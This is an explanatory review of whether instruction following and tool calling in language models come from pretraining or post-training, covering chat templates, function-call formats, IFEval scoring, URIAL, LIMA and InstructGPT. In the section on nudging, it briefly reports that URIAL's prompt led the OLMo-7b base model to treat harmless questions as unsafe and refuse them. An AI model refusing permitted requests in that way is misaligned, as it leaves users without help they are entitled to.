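# Instruction following and tool calling in language models: what comes from training and what a prompt can elicit

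## What instruction following, tool calling and constrained output consist of

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots and software agents built on such models rely on three behaviours. In instruction following, the output fulfils a request. In tool calling, the output names an outside program, such as a weather service, and gives the inputs it needs. In constrained output, the text keeps to a format that other software can read, such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. Developers train models for all three, but a model without that training will sometimes do them too, given the right prompt, and researchers disagree about how much the training adds. Part of the disagreement comes from treating each behaviour as a single ability when it consists of several.

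### From predicting text to answering requests

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Key Concepts*, part of Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens. At each step, the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

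Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, so that real text gets a high probability. For a text of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, training minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, builds this formula up from scratch and points out that the first step of assistant training uses the very same one. Only the data change.

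After pretraining, many developers train the model further on a smaller, selected mix of data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places this stage, called mid-training, between pretraining and assistant training. Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but typically blends general text with mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and instruction data. The weights before any assistant training are called the base model. A base model may therefore have been trained on web text alone or on a mix that already included instructions with good responses.

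Post-training covers everything after pretraining and often begins with instruction tuning on pairs of an instruction and a good response. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, describes two differences from pretraining: markers separate the instruction from the response, and only the response's tokens count towards the loss. The model is therefore trained to write responses, not requests. Preference training takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the one raters preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

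Pretraining does not single out an answer as the right text to follow a question. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated this in January 2022 with the company's GPT-3. *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022) reports his example: someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, then another about the big bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike said that the model guesses how the text would continue on some random webpage. Many webpages list similar prompts, and on such a page the most likely text after one prompt is the next prompt. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations and ratings, replied with a sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures.

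### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an application offers a weather tool and its user types "What is the weather in Oslo?" The developer has already described the tool, usually as a JSON schema, a formal list of inputs and their types. Adapted from the example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the description might run:

```json
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Current weather for one place",
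 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "location": {"type": "string", "description": "City and country"},
     "units": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
   "required": ["location", "units"]}}
```

According to Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the step that turns a function into a schema leaves out the function's body, so the prompt doesn't include the code that fetches the weather. The model receives only the function's name, inputs and descriptions.

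A chat template then turns the description and the question into one string. With Qwen3, the string starts with a start-of-turn marker and the word "system". The next part, headed "# Tools", contains a plain English sentence permitting function calls, the schema between a pair of tags, and an instruction to write each call as a JSON object between another pair of tags. An end-of-turn marker closes this turn. The user's question follows between the same two markers, with the word "user" in place of "system". The string ends with a start marker and the word "assistant", which makes an answer the likely continuation. Without this ending, a model may continue the user's message, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*.

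The turn markers are single tokens reserved for this use. Patel explains that somebody could type an ordinary text delimiter such as "User:" inside a question, whereas a new token has no ordinary spelling that could collide with it. The choice of marker is arbitrary, and two chat models fine-tuned from the same Mistral-7B base use different ones. However, Hugging Face warns that performance is drastically worse if the markers differ from those used in training. Qwen says its own base models have not learned the template at all.

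A model with the right training continues the string with an opening tag, then this, then a closing tag and the end-of-turn marker:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Oslo, Norway", "units": "celsius"}}
```

Neither "Norway" nor "celsius" appears in the question. Hugging Face shows the same thing in a recorded output for Paris, where an 8-billion-parameter model filled in "Paris, France" and "celsius", though a system message had asked for the unit used locally.

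So far the model has produced text and nothing else. Outside software has to find the JSON, parse it, run the weather function and collect the result, perhaps this:

```json
{"temperature": 4, "unit": "C"}
```

The software appends the result to the string and runs the model again. In Qwen3's template, the result goes in a special user turn with its own tags. The string now contains the question, the call and the result, so the likely continuation is "It is 4 °C in Oslo." The user sees only that sentence.

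Other models do the same job with other strings. OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the "harmony" format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, describes tools in a notation borrowed from the programming language TypeScript:

```
type get_weather = (_: { location: string, units: "celsius" | "fahrenheit" }) => any;
```

The call puts the tool's name in the message header, as `to=functions.get_weather`, leaves only the arguments in the body, and ends with a token that signals a tool call. It contains the same information as Qwen's version, and a programmer could convert one into the other with a few lines of code. The models don't handle a different format as easily. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a prompt in the wrong format will at least make function calling worse.

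Native tool calling uses the format and layout the model saw in training, while prompted tool calling describes the tools and the format in ordinary prompt text. The two overlap because native calling can also put tool descriptions in the prompt as text, as OpenAI does in the system message. Qwen's *Function Calling* describes the whole process as essentially prompt engineering that anyone could do by hand.

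OpenAI cautions that putting a JSON schema in the prompt influences a gpt-oss model's output, but that full adherence requires enforcing a grammar during generation. Software does this through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the grammar. For OpenAI's hosted models, a "strict" setting makes tool calls match the schema reliably. With the setting off, calls may not match it.

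### Where the chain can break

A correct answer about Oslo needs several things to go right, and each can fail while the others hold.

Understanding a request and being disposed to act on it are the hardest pair to tell apart from a model's output. GPT-3's list of further requests also asked for explanations for a six-year-old, so the model had plainly picked up much of what the prompt was about. Chan and colleagues note that textbooks contain worked examples of mistakes, which give a wrong answer and then explain why it is wrong, and they found such passages in the pretraining data of the open model OLMo 2. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be faithfully reproducing this kind of text. They conclude that nobody should take a base model's output as a genuine attempt at the right answer. A right answer may also be a by-product of some surface pattern, so a single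 answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether the model has the ability.

The next three parts are choosing a tool, filling in its arguments and writing the call in valid syntax. A model can choose the wrong tool, such as one for wind speed. It can choose the right tool but fill in the wrong arguments, such as "Oslo, Minnesota" for a user in Norway. Or it can get both right but leave out a closing brace, so that the parser rejects the call. Engineers treat these as separate faults and fix them in different ways. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than twenty functions at the start of a turn, which helps the model choose the right one. It also advises developers never to make the model fill in an argument the application already knows.

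Knowing when not to call a tool is a separate skill. If a user asks who wrote *Peer Gynt* and the only available tool reports the weather, the model should make no calls. By default, OpenAI's interface lets the model decide how many calls to make, but a developer can also require at least one call, require a particular function, or forbid calls. If an experimenter requires a call to the weather function, the test measures only arguments and syntax, because the model no longer chooses a tool or decides whether to call one.

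A model also has to do all of this consistently over many turns. *CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, reports accuracy at each turn and, separately, the share of conversations in which every turn satisfied every instruction in force. The two can differ widely, because errors accumulate over a conversation. If a model gets each turn right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten turns without an error only about 60% of the time.

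### Four ways of asking

A base model's response to the Oslo question depends heavily on the surrounding text. The bare request is the question alone, which leaves unclear what sort of document it belongs to. A transcript frame makes this clear by presenting the question as part of a conversation with a helpful assistant. Written instructions go further by stating in prose what tools exist, when to use them and what a call looks like. Worked examples demonstrate tool use through several complete pairs of request and call placed before the real request. Picking up a task from such examples, with the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning.

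Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, tried the transcript frame on several base models. The prompt described a very intelligent bot that always gives useful replies, then showed a user asking it for a synonym for "bright". The smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model, produced alternating speaker labels with nothing between them. The next size up offered "bright" as a synonym for "bright", and the largest printed question marks. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which is smaller than the two largest GPT-2 models but was trained on far more data, wrote that brightness is a synonym for illumination. It then wrote the user's next question and answered it.

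Thomas concludes that a sufficiently advanced base model can work as a chatbot without instruction tuning. One prompt per model is weak evidence for that, and Qwen's answer is not quite a synonym for "bright". The contrast with GPT-2 is still striking, though Thomas wonders whether Qwen's training data contained many transcripts. Running on into the user's next line is a separate failing, since a usable assistant has to stop. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, count knowing when to elaborate and when to end among the things fine-tuning teaches. Thomas also admits to an earlier mistake, since text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that first made the transcript trick look so good, had already had instruction training.

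### How IFEval scores an answer

IFEval is the measure most often used to support claims about instruction following. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) limits the test to instructions a short program can check, so that it needs neither human raters nor a second model as judge. The test covers 25 types of instruction, including word counts, required or forbidden words, a fixed closing phrase, all lowercase, and JSON output. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions.

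Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, an implementation from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an example prompt that asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III of Tripoli in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. Each of these three instructions is checked separately. A 280-word summary with no commas and four highlighted sections would score two out of three at the instruction level but zero at the prompt level, because a prompt counts only if every instruction in it passes.

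Each of those scores has a strict and a loose version. The strict version checks the output exactly as generated. The loose version also checks the output with asterisks removed, the first line removed, the last line removed, and every combination of these. That makes eight versions of the output, including the original, and an instruction passes if any of them satisfies it. Loose scoring keeps a response from failing only because it opens with "Sure, here it is:" or puts the required closing phrase in bold. It also passes some responses that should fail, such as one that meets its word limit only after the first line is removed.

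In 2023, the same set of GPT-4 responses scored 76.9% on IFEval's strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.4% on its loose instruction-level accuracy. Inspect Evals averages four figures, the strict and loose accuracies at both the prompt and instruction levels, which would give about 81%. Comparing two published IFEval scores therefore requires knowing which figure each one is.

IFEval's checks test only the form of the output, not whether it answers the request, so a base model can pass them without answering. For example, it can pass a "no commas" check by continuing the prompt with another prompt of the same kind that has no commas, or pass "at least 400 words" by rambling past 400 words. A middling IFEval score from a base model could therefore reflect a lot of instruction following or only a little.

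### Three readings of the question

The question "Can a base model follow instructions and call tools?" has at least three meanings, and the answer for the same model can differ between them.

Whether a prompt can elicit a behaviour may mean whether any prompt ever produces it. Taken literally, the answer is always yes, because the network gives every token a probability above zero, so any correct tool call will eventually appear with enough sampling. The question is therefore interesting only if the success rate must be well above chance and the prompt must not contain the answer. Even then, failing to find such a prompt proves little, because an untried one might work.

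The "does it by default" reading concerns what a model does when given the bare request, or whatever plain wording an ordinary user would type. GPT-3 fails in this sense in the moon landing example.

The third reading, "does it reliably", is much stricter, and post-trained models fall short of it too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten close variants of each IFEval prompt, made by rewording it, adding a harmless extra instruction or changing a number. A model gets credit only if it passes all ten. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, from 95.9% on the original test to about 78%. The score of the small post-trained Qwen3-0.6B fell by 61.8%. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" turned many passes into failures. Since assistants also fail some variants, a fair comparison with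 a base model looks at how often each fails.

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts. It based this on the training having used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. OpenAI's raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs even when GPT-3 got a prefix meant to put it into an "instruction-following mode". That is good evidence about what GPT-3 did with that prefix, but it leaves open whether another prefix would have closed the gap.

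Three positions have grown up around the question:

- Pretraining supplies the ability, and a well-made prompt can bring it out.
- Post-training instils the behaviour, which the base model does not have in any useful sense.
- The ability is there after pretraining, but prompts reach it only with effort and unevenly, and post-training makes it cheap to reach.

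## The view that pretraining supplies the ability and a prompt brings it out

This view makes two claims. The first is that a base model learns nearly everything it needs to answer a request just from predicting text. The second is that a model will write a good answer if the preceding text makes one likely enough, so a well-made prompt can do most of what post-training does. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, and much of the evidence bears on only one of them.

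### GPT-3 and a prompt for an assistant

The view goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3 on tasks without changing its weights. The prompt contained an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit, usually ten to a hundred (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot result matched the state of the art for models answering without looking anything up, including models fine-tuned for the task.

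Adding examples to a zero-shot prompt often raised scores more for larger models. Brown and colleagues also pointed out that a bare instruction can be unfairly hard. Even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres would be unsure what it should contain, so a poor response is weak evidence about a model's ability. When given examples, GPT-3 still struggled with ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and with some reading comprehension tests. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one it saw in pretraining. Recognition fits the present view better, because the examples would then only need to indicate the task.

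In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic moved from single tasks to a general assistant. Before the user's message, they placed 14 invented conversations, totalling 4,600 words, in which a polite and accurate assistant helps a person. Two of the researchers had written the conversations ad hoc, before any of the tests existed. Given this prompt, base models of up to 52 billion parameters held open-ended conversations with hired workers, who could ask for help with any text-based task.

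None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant turning down a harmful request. Even so, the prompt made models better at picking the harmless response on the authors' own test questions. The prompt couldn't have taught them this by example, so they must have filled in the rest of the character from pretraining. Smaller models paid a price, writing worse Python code with the prompt than without it, whereas the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models wrote better code with it. (All the models in the coding test had extra training on code.)

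Askell and colleagues didn't have the workers compare prompted models with unprompted ones, because the unprompted models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop in the right place. That was reasonable, but it means the human ratings can't show how much the prompt added. They do show that a prompt with 14 conversations worked somewhat better than a prompt with one.

The same team then moved the prompt's effect into the weights, a method they call context distillation. They trained a copy of the model to predict, without the prompt, what the original predicted with it. The loss is

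$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model, $p_\theta$ the copy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It reaches zero when the copy behaves as though the prompt were always there. Workers preferred the prompted model to the distilled copy only about 53% of the time. So a model can owe its assistant manner to fine-tuning even though the fine-tuning added nothing that a prompt hadn't already produced. Askell and colleagues still expected prompts to have significant limits. They worried that a prompted model only imitates some blend of its training data, and might for instance imply that it can book a flight.

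### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023; not the Zhou of IFEval) contains the best-known statement of the pretraining claim. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (here, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Zhou, Liu and colleagues reasoned that if post-training mostly teaches a style, a small set of examples should be enough.

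To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with good responses. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied 400, wikiHow 200, and a Reddit forum for short fiction 150. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all kept to the style of a helpful assistant. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning.

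Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is cleaner because both models started from the same base model. Workers tended to prefer LIMA, even though Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples. In experiments on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality raised helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind did little.

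Zhou and colleagues took the small dataset as evidence about pretraining because 1,000 examples are too few to contain the knowledge LIMA displayed when it planned trips and speculated about alternate history. LIMA was trained only on these examples after pretraining, so any facts in its answers that weren't in the examples came from pretraining.

That argument is strong for knowledge but weaker for behaviour. A thousand examples can't teach a model geography, but they may be enough to teach it to answer a question and then stop, and even that small amount of training may be necessary. LIMA could hold a conversation although its training set contained no dialogues, but adding just 30 dialogues improved its conversations dramatically. Its success supports the claim that pretraining supplies the ability, but doesn't test whether a prompt alone can bring it out, because fine-tuning changed the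 model's weights.

Later papers state the view more strongly. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that instruction tuning does not add knowledge or skills. When tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, models learnt only how to open a response and which stylistic words to use. Tuning all the weights made their knowledge worse. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning, citing a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples. It concludes that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. The strength of these claims depends on what counts as a "capability". The original hypothesis leaves the term undefined, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make it precise.

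### URIAL: three fixed examples in place of training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether a prompt can bring out abilities a model gained in pretraining. They first examined which tokens post-training changes. They had the tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and checked where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

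With Llama-2-7b as the base model and Llama-2-7b-chat as the tuned one, 77.7% of positions in the answers to 1,000 questions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Two other pairs of models also had only a small share of shifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", and refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Facts were mostly at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the word "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were unshifted. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of an answer and less and less as it went on.

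If training mainly changes stylistic words, a prompt might supply the style instead. Lin and colleagues use the same 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, for every question. It opens with a system text introducing a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with questions and answers under separate headings. The text describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest. Under its instructions, answers should be detailed, well structured and engaging in tone, and must not contain false or harmful content. The assistant may decline controversial topics.

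Three worked examples follow:

- Someone asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole their money. The answer sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to a trusted person or reporting the theft.
- Someone asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answer gives six numbered techniques, a reminder about the law and an offer of further help.
- Someone asks for common types of renewable energy. The answer greets the user and gives a numbered list, each item with a name, a colon and an explanation.

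The user's question comes last, under the same heading as the others, and the base model writes what follows.

The team tried this on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored 800 ordinary ones from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored 200 harmful ones for safety. The base models had seen no instruction tuning. The averages were:

| Base model | Question in a plain template | URIAL | Tuned version |
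|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Safety accounts for only part of the jump from the plain template. On helpfulness alone, Llama-2-70b went from 3.70 to 4.72, against 4.50 for its tuned version. A different set of three examples gave Mistral-7b almost the same average (4.64) as the original set. Lin and colleagues also tried retrieving the examples most similar to each question from an index of 800,000. With Llama-2-7b this scored 3.72, well below URIAL's 4.33. That fixed examples did better than similar ones is perhaps the paper's best evidence for the view, since URIAL's answer about solar panels supplied a manner of answering but no information that would help with most of the test questions.

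Still, the test suited URIAL, because the team modelled the style of its examples on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and those two models then did the judging. People comparing pairs of answers agreed with the automatic verdicts 87.8% of the time, so the scores don't just reflect the judging models' bias, though people may like the same style. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, and say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning. Tool calling matters most for agents. According to PromptLayer's *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, a later retest by Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL still falls short of instruction fine-tuning.

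### Prompted base models against their tuned versions

If post-training only exposes abilities the base model already has, tuned models should succeed and fail on the same tasks as their base models do with good prompts. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by instruction-tuning 90 models from Llama-2 and Mistral base models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They did the tuning themselves, so they knew exactly which tasks each model had trained on. They gave the tuned models only a request and the base models worked examples of the task, then compared the scores task by task.

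The two sets of scores were positively correlated, to a statistically significant degree. On tasks unlike anything in the tuning data, the tuned and prompted models performed most alike, and no tuned model solved a task that its base model couldn't solve with examples. Both kinds of model did worse on harder prompts, including ones in Scottish Gaelic, and when meaningful labels such as "Premise" were replaced with "Input 1".

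In another experiment, they trained models to write their own worked examples of a task before answering it, then gave those examples to the untuned base model. This worked even on tasks absent from the tuning data. The tuned model had evidently learnt to recognise which task a request called for, and the base model could perform the task once it had seen examples.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some tasks are hard for every model, and that alone would make the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also chose not to compare the scores' absolute levels, because tuned models had seen far more data than a few examples provide. The finding that tuning enabled no new task is stronger evidence, but it covers only fairly small models and mostly conventional language tests, with no tool calls.

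In some newer results, base models even outperform their instruction-tuned versions. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared released base models, some of which may include mid-training, with their tuned versions, at sizes from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations chosen because it lies outside the usual benchmarks, the base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs tabulated. Kimi-K2's base model scored 76.2% and its tuned version 70.1%, while Llama3-70B's base model scored 51.7% and its tuned version 44.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no worked examples in the prompt, the tuned Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points below its base model, and the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 31.2 points below its own.

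There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. A model got credit if any of 20 attempts was right, which favours models with more varied attempts. A special procedure also started each of the base models' attempts with a different first token, while the tuned models simply sampled repeatedly. Munjal and colleagues leave a test with identical sampling to future work. In the MedCalc results, two unrelated 3-billion-parameter base models have identical scores in six of seven categories, so at least one row is probably a mistake. The grading program also affected the results, and changing it shrank Qwen3-14B's gap on another mathematics test from 10.8 points to 0.8.

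The large GSM8K gaps almost certainly don't reflect lost ability, because the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 95.8% when its prompt included eight worked examples. So a tuned model can also fail under one prompt and succeed under another. The results still give the view more modest support, because with generous sampling, large base models are competitive with their tuned versions at calculation. Small base models are not always competitive. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, tuning raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score from 29.0% to 67.2%.

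### How much a few tokens can change

Lin and colleagues found that post-training changes few tokens, but this is weak evidence that it does little. At every position in their count, the base model is given the chat model's answer so far, so it never has to continue from its own opening or its own mistakes. Llama-2-7b-chat's answers averaged 247 words, so 7.8% of tokens is at least nineteen places per answer where the base model would probably have written something else. One different choice near the start, such as a second question in place of "Here are", can turn the rest into a different document.

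Two models will also agree often because much of any text is easy to predict. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison between a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, and a base model with about a twentieth of the parameters. The small model's first choice still matched at roughly 70% of positions, not far below the 77.7% for the Llama-2 pair, but this doesn't show that it has most of the large model's ability in mathematics. Li and colleagues also found that the mismatch between the models persists through a long answer instead of fading, and infer that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

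Changing a few tokens of a base model's answer tests this view directly. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model wrote the answer, but a small tuned model supplied one word whenever the base model was unsure of its next token. One problem asked how many slices of apple three children ate in total if a girl ate one, her sister ate one more than she did, and her brother ate one more than the sister. Llama-2-70b on its own added 1 + 1 + 1, answered three, and then began another question. With a few words from a tuned model a tenth of its size, the answer opened with an offer to solve the problem step by step, worked through it and reached six.

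Over eleven benchmarks, this raised the base Gemma-2-27b's average from 12.4% to 70.3%, close to the tuned version's 74.4%, though only about 5% of the tokens came from the helper. The result supports the pretraining claim well, since most of the content came from the base model, and using a larger base model helped much more than using a larger helper. But it also means that one token in twenty can make a nearly useless model good. Calling those tokens "stylistic" understates their effect, because a phrase like "let's solve this step by step" changes which calculation comes next.

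Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this steering with a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. For an answer of $N$ tokens with total entropy $H$, a measure of unpredictability, it is

$$B = \exp(H/N)$$

Post-training can cut the effective number of plausible next tokens at the beginning of an answer from about 12 to 1.2. Giving a base model a short opening in an assistant's style narrows its choices in much the same way. This helps explain why URIAL's prompt works on base models, although a narrower set of continuations isn't necessarily more accurate.

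Reinforcement learning shows the same pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found that training barely changed the model's predictions at more than 83% of token positions under one recipe and more than 98% under another. The team then swapped tokens between the trained and base models as they solved competition mathematics problems. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers progressively recovered the gains from training, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed those gains. Supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at far more positions, a contrast that *The Imitation Game* (2026) also reports, so the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how much a model has improved.

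These experiments do not directly test the claim about prompts, because a trained model chose the helpful tokens to fit the answer so far, whereas a fixed prompt has to elicit them in advance. For comparison, Fei and colleagues ran URIAL's three-example prompt on the same eleven benchmarks. The prompt raised Gemma-2-27b's score from 12.4% to 59.8%, about three quarters of the way to the tuned model's score, and Llama-2-70b's from 33.8% to 47.6%, about three fifths of the way. It lowered the score of OLMo-7b, a weaker base model, from 28.9% to 16.2%. The prompt led OLMo to treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them, and the model got none of a set of coin-flip puzzles right.

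## The view that training instils the behaviour

People who hold that training instils the behaviour point to the gap that remained between base models and their tuned versions when the base models were given URIAL's prompt. They can accept that a model's facts and most of its skills come from pretraining, but they deny that a base model follows instructions in any sense an ordinary user would recognise. A base model needs a good prompt and suitable sampling settings, and it does worse as a conversation gets longer or requirements are added, whereas a trained model answers anyone who types a request.

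### InstructGPT against a prompted GPT-3

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. They first fine-tuned it on contractors' demonstrations of good responses to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to make responses with a high predicted rank more likely.

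Raters then compared responses to new prompts from OpenAI's customers. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time (±3 points). When GPT-3 also got a prefix with worked examples, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). The prefix cut InstructGPT's advantage from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, but did not eliminate it.

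Two authors competed to write the prefix. Each spent an hour working with GPT-3 and submitted two prefixes, and the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model won. The prompted baseline therefore uses the best of four attempts, and someone with a week would probably have found a better prefix. However, the reward model was trained on the contractors' preferences, so its scores were a good guide to which prefix the raters would like.

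The test prompts were a bigger worry, because customers had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. Most of these prompts were not phrased as instructions, because their writers had designed them for GPT-3 to continue. This second comparison may be better evidence than the prefix, because many people wrote the prompts and each had a reason to get something useful out of GPT-3.

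InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did, and it ignored the instruction altogether less often. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The choice of training data also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix, and worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues think this is because the collections consist largely of tasks such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

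A further result complicates both views. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained very few examples of either. GPT-3 could do the same tasks but needed more careful prompting. The skill was evidently there before fine-tuning, and the habit of using it on request generalised well beyond the fine-tuning examples.

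### URIAL on a harder test

Prompting had improved by the time of URIAL, which came close to tuned models, and sometimes beat them, on Lin and colleagues' own test. Zhao and colleagues checked it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10. Their comparison covers nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, to which OpenAI gave them access. Six of the nine pairs show the pattern:

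| Model | Turn 1, base with URIAL | Turn 1, tuned | Turn 2, base with URIAL | Turn 2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than tuning on the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used themselves. On the second turn, it scored lower with every model. GPT-4 had the widest gap, averaging 6.50 with URIAL and 8.99 after tuning.

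From the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the Llama 3 of the same size, the tuned model's first-turn score rose by 1.6 points, while the base model's score with URIAL rose by 0.1. If the prompt exposed whatever the base model could do, a better base model should have gained more. It's also possible that three short examples in one fixed style limit the score, however good the model is.

Part of URIAL's success comes from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues generated text at temperature zero, always taking the most probable token, with a penalty on repeating earlier tokens. Under those settings, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Its score depended heavily on the temperature without examples but was steadier with URIAL, and the tuned version did about equally well under every setting tried. A base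 model that scores 6.61 without examples is following some instructions, which supports the opposing view. But a good answer was only the base model's most probable continuation, while training made good answers common enough that even fairly random sampling produces them.

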